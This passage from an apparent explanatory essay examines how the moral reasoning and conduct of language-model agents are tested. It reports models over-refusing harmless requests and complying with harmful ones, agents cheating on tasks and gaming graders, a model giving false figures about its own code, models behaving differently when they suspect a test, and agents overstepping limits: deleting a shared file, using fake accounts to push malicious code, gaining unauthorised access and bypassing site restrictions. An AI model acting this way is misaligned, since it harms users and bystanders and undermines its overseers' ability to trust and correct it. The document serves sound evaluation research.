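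The two small models make the rubric scores harder to interpret. LLaMA 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either it knows as much about moral considerations as a much larger model, or the measure does not distinguish well between good and mediocre reasoning. A long list of general points may cover most of what a philosopher would mention, and the score has no penalty for padding. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a rubric shows knowledge, while an ordinary answer also requires organising that knowledge. Nobody can say whether 89% is at, above or below the level of an expert without knowing how much of one philosopher's rubric a second philosopher would cover.

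Lazar also reports progress on the weakness he and Kilov had found. His group generated more than 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and asked newer models to pick out the relevant features before and after adding distractions. The models picked largely the same features both times. A very small model did badly with the distractions, so the test can detect at least gross failures, but Lazar acknowledges that it may not be hard enough to distinguish good models from excellent ones.

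He is less satisfied with how consistent a model's judgments are across cases. His group took 100 statements that each involved a quantity and wrote seven versions of each, ranging from less to more desirable. A series might, for example, run from saving one life to saving a thousand. The models then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed half the time. If a model's preferences are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same alternative. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence. A model trained only to predict text, without further training as an assistant, scored 10%.

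This fits the findings of Wasson and colleagues. A model may list every consideration a philosopher would mention and still weigh them differently when the order of the options is swapped. A test that scores the list would miss this, even though someone asking for advice usually needs the weighing more than the list.

Lazar's group also found that many models are bad at recognising when a rule does not deserve obedience. They wrote requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, where helping would harm nobody, and mixed in requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Grok complied with both kinds, including many of the clearly harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. A test that scored only the harmful requests would have ranked the GPT models above Grok without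 showing that the GPT models also barely distinguished between the two kinds.

Lazar attributes this to how developers train models to follow rules, not to an inability to understand the cases. He distinguishes the ability to work out what is right from the disposition to do it. Most of his group's tests concern the ability, so a high score does not show what a model will do when it can act.

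## Language-model agents in simulated moral situations

A model may know what is right and still not do it, and this matters most when the model can act. An agent is a language model with tools for things like editing files, running commands or filling in web forms, and it may take hundreds of steps between a request and the result. To find out how an agent behaves, researchers usually put it in an artificial situation where it could do wrong, and watch. (The simulation surrounds the machine here, whereas the rescue robot had a simulator inside it.)

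### Building a test of conduct

The startup Gray Swan tests whether agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) describes one case in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of software files that several teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without filing a report.

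A simulated moral test of a language-model agent needs a scenario, tools, an incentive to act badly, repeated runs and a judge. Choosing each of these involves a moral decision as well as a technical one.

The scenario determines who can be wronged. If the designers had left out the other team, deleting the largest file would have been a sensible solution.

The agent's tools determine whether it can complete its task without doing damage. An agent that can ask the other team about the file has little excuse for deleting it. If the agent can only delete files, and people need all of them, it must either do damage or abandon the task. Testers who count the deletion as a failure in that case have decided that the agent should abandon the task.

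Testers also decide how much temptation is fair and how clearly to forbid cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% when the instructions did not mention cheating, and 8.5% when they listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Which rate matters depends on what people are entitled to expect. If an assistant should be honest without being told, the relevant rate is 33.0%.

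Because a model's behaviour varies by chance, testers repeat each scenario and average the results. A plain average gives every scenario equal weight, so destroying a colleague's work counts as much as a harmless trick on a practice exercise.

Finally, the judge (a person, a program or another language model) labels each run. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should not. The last criterion requires somebody to decide where the boundary is.

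### Adventure games, dilemmas and teams

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), an early large test of this kind, used existing stories. Alexander Pan and colleagues collected 134 text adventure games, in which the player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. Language models labelled the games' more than half a million scenes for harms such as deception and for attempts to gain power, so the researchers could count an agent's wrongs as well as its points. Agents that pursued points tended to do more harm. Instructing agents to behave morally reduced the harm but usually also lowered their scores somewhat.

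The adventure games offered far more variety than a handful of trolley problems, but villainy is often part of the fun in such games, so an agent that betrays an ally may only be playing as the game's writer intended.

Steffen Backmann and colleagues made the conflict between ethics and reward more explicit in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025). They had language models play two standard games from economics, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In both, each player earns more by not cooperating, but everyone earns less if nobody cooperates. The researchers added three kinds of moral context to the games, and varied how the opponent behaved and whether the agent's survival was at risk. No model behaved morally throughout. The test treats cooperation as the moral choice, which is reasonable when the agent has made a promise but less obvious when the other player has already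 broken one.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents affect each other. "Reward hacking" is the usual term for passing an automated check by cheating on the task. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and in some experiments they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

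| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| First round, with nothing in the shared record | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat | 34% |
| New problem, after earlier seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem, after earlier seeing an empty record | 32% |

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. Testing a single agent could therefore badly mislead a company about how a team of them would behave.

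The number of agents makes these results precise for the six models, but they are much weaker evidence about any other model. The label "cheating" in the first row is also slightly open to dispute. An agent that had learned that passing work would be accepted arguably followed the rule it was given, although most employers would disagree.

### What 25 scenarios support

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. For its cheating test, *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

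The last column of the table gives the chance that a model would cheat at least once in ten similar tasks, if its cheating rate stayed the same and the tasks were independent.

| Model | Cheating rate | At least one cheat in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 57% |
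| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | over 99% |

The gap between the top and bottom agents is too large to be due to chance, so someone choosing an agent for tasks like these has good reason to prefer Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The 0.8% average over 25 scenarios is harder to interpret. It could come from a model that cheats in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, or from a model that cheats very occasionally in all of them. The first model has a specific weakness that its developers might find and fix, while the second could cheat in almost any situation.

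Cheating does seem concentrated in some cases. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher who posts as peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2 on another set of environments. The model hardly ever cheated in most of them, but it cheated so often in two that its average cheating rate was about 10%.

To see why this matters, suppose a model cheats half the time in 2 of 25 scenarios and never in the rest, which gives an average of 4%. If the scenarios are a random sample of the situations of interest, the 95% margin of error for all such situations is roughly

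$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{w}{m}\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of scenarios and $m$ is the number of runs of each. The variance between the scenarios' cheating rates is $\sigma^2$, here 0.0184, and $w$ is the average variance of a single run within a scenario, here 0.02. More runs shrink only the second term.

| Test | Margin for these scenarios | Margin for all such situations |
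|---|---|---|
| 25 scenarios, 5 runs each | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 25 scenarios, 500 runs each | 0.25 points | 5.3 points |
| 100 scenarios, 5 runs each | 1.2 points | 2.9 points |

As with rewordings of one moral dilemma, repeating the same scenarios hardly improves the estimate for new ones. Writing 75 more scenarios takes far fewer runs and halves the wider margin. (A cheating rate can't be negative, so a proper interval would be lopsided, but the pattern would be the same.)

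A model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still cheat in up to about 11% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence. If scenarios in the same environment tend to have the same outcome, the effective sample size is closer to 11 than to 25, and the limit rises to about 24%. The actual scenarios aren't a random sample, because researchers wrote them to see whether agents would cheat.

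Results for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 show how much the choice of scenarios can matter. The two models tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, but on the benchmark that peralice used, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs, three times as often as Fable 5.2. The two tests may also have differed in how runs were judged.

### A million uses

If their rates held in ordinary use, Astra would cheat about 8,000 times in a million tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 628,000 times.

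Both figures probably overstate the problem, since many ordinary tasks offer no opportunity to cheat. If one task in a hundred resembled the test scenarios, and Astra never cheated on the others, it would cheat about 80 times in a million tasks. But nobody knows the actual proportion, and it would differ between a company that uses agents to summarise meetings and one that lets them manage its servers.

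The rate also leaves out how bad each case is. Deleting one patient database could be a disaster, far worse than skipping a unit test eighty times. Serious harms are presumably much rarer than cheating in general, so they are hard to measure for the same reason fatal crashes are. Supporting a claim that disasters occur in at most one in a million tasks would take about 3 million runs without one, in scenarios where a disaster could happen.

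### Deciding whether an agent cheated

At rates as low as 0.8%, the judge's mistakes can matter more than the number of runs. Let $p$ be the true cheating rate, $s$ the share of cheating runs that the judge catches and $f$ the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

$$sp + f(1-p)$$

If $f$ were 1%, a perfectly honest model would score 1%, worse than Astra's score. The same error would barely change the score of a model that cheats in most of its runs.

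Automated judges' performance depends on the cases they assess. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems with easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the file that contained the tests. They compared a language-model judge with human reviewers and other checks, and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases.

Long records are much harder. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reported on a test in which Meta's researchers gave models 169 records of AI agents doing research. People had checked every record and marked the commands that amounted to cheating. On average, a record contained 264 commands, and typically only one was a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of about 65 out of 100. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of accusations that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of cheats found:

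$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the judge's precision and recall were equal, it would miss about 35% of the cheating commands, and about 35% of the commands it flagged would not be cheating. Finding the exact command is harder than recognising that a run contains cheating, so these error rates don't apply directly to a test like Gray Swan's.

People make mistakes too. When peralice read the runs in which Fable 5.2 had supposedly cheated, the model's explanations were so convincing that the judge seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had given false figures for what was in its own code.

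*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks, and a program can detect when an agent uses one, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the record. This makes the label much more reliable for the planted shortcuts. But the more a shortcut looks like a deliberate trap, the less an agent's response to it may show about how the agent behaves elsewhere.

### Suspecting a test

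A language model, unlike a robot in a simulated corridor, may recognize from the details of a situation that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes this as a growing problem for OpenAI. This kind of simulation gap may widen as models improve, even if the simulator stays the same.

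Trustworthy tests matter more if agents are hard to supervise once in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better as a result. It might dismiss the suspicion, or it might behave the same either way. A model that understands its situation well should also be expected to notice when it is being tested. To interpret its suspicions, evaluators would want to know how often it suspects a test during ordinary work. If it did so just as often, its behaviour in tests could be a fair sample of its behaviour in use.

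A good result is less informative when the model often suspects a test. Suppose a model completes 1,000 runs without a failure, but says in 900 of them that it may be in a test. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the 1,000 runs support a failure rate of at most about 0.3%. If suspicion always prevents bad behaviour, only the other 100 runs count, and they support a rate of at most about 3%. Those 100 runs may be unusual, since something about them kept the model from mentioning a test. The model may also have suspected a test in some of them without saying so.

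cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that developers should report how much a model's behaviour changes, as well as how often it notices a test. Anthropic had scored transcripts of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of them, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, this leaves open whether the model's behaviour became better or worse, and by how much.

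In one environment where models tended to cheat, peralice added a line to the instructions identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

This is good evidence that the added line affected Fable 5.2 in that environment, though peralice calls the work tentative. The reason is less certain. The line may have made the model think someone was watching, or simply reminded it that its behaviour mattered, as Kouremetis's warnings did. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. In peralice's view, it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

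### Mistaking real people for simulated ones

The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model than Mythos 5.2, a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. The 95% interval for repeats of the same exercise is about 11% to 35%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

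Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its arguments for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

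Mythos 5's belief is a poor excuse if the model had no good grounds for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents that are easier to excuse. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models had some reason to think nobody could be hurt, although a careful model might have noticed signs that its targets were real.

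Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the victims are imaginary. This seems right for any agent that will have access to real systems, since an agent that attacks people it believes are simulated could harm real people if it is mistaken. A model's suspicion that a scenario is simulated weakens the evidence from a clean run, because the model may have been behaving well for the test, but it does much less to excuse a failure.

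Newer models have behaved better in such tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether this comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. The results would be the same under either explanation, so repeating the tests will not settle the matter unless researchers can vary that awareness.

### Forms on real websites

Some harmful behaviour came to light only because agents were using real websites. On October 9, 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude:

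- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its own tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

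When an agent submits a form wrongly on a real website, somebody may act on it. A simulation can easily miss the resulting harm because nobody receives the form on an imitation website. If the judge checks only whether the agent completed its task, the run may even count as a success. The test can detect the harm only if its designers have included the recipient's interests in the scenario.

The incidents show that such behaviour can happen outside scenarios designed to provoke it. They do not give a failure rate, which would require knowing how many times Claude had the opportunity to do something similar and how many cases went unnoticed.

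*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by ending live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, who never agreed to take part in an experiment, but it also makes the evaluations less like ordinary use, where people want agents to search the web and fill in forms. Testers of these agents have to balance realism against the safety of bystanders as well as against coverage, the trade-off Webster and colleagues faced with their handover robot.

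### Making tests more realistic

AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. A realistic copy of a website also lets testers see what an agent would submit without sending it to anyone. Testers can check a copy against real events, much as Webster and colleagues corrected their simulator with data from volunteers. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly found that their simulated exercise reproduced the kind of reasoning seen in the original incident.

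Another method is to examine records of what agents have already done. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The transcripts come from tests and training as well as other work, but nobody had to stage a new temptation. The judge is again the weak point, because if Claude has blind spots about its own behaviour, they may also affect its review. An earlier, narrower search had also missed a set of transcripts that contained one of the four incidents.

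User reports can suggest situations that testers have not thought of. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An automated classifier labelled 6.0% as reward hacking, 43.4% as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to complain about a deleted file than about a cheat they never noticed, so these shares don't reliably show how common each problem is. Still, they suggest that a test of cheating covers only a small part of what people object to. A test based on these complaints might include an agent that tries to help by submitting a form without being asked, and the testers would have to decide when help becomes interference.
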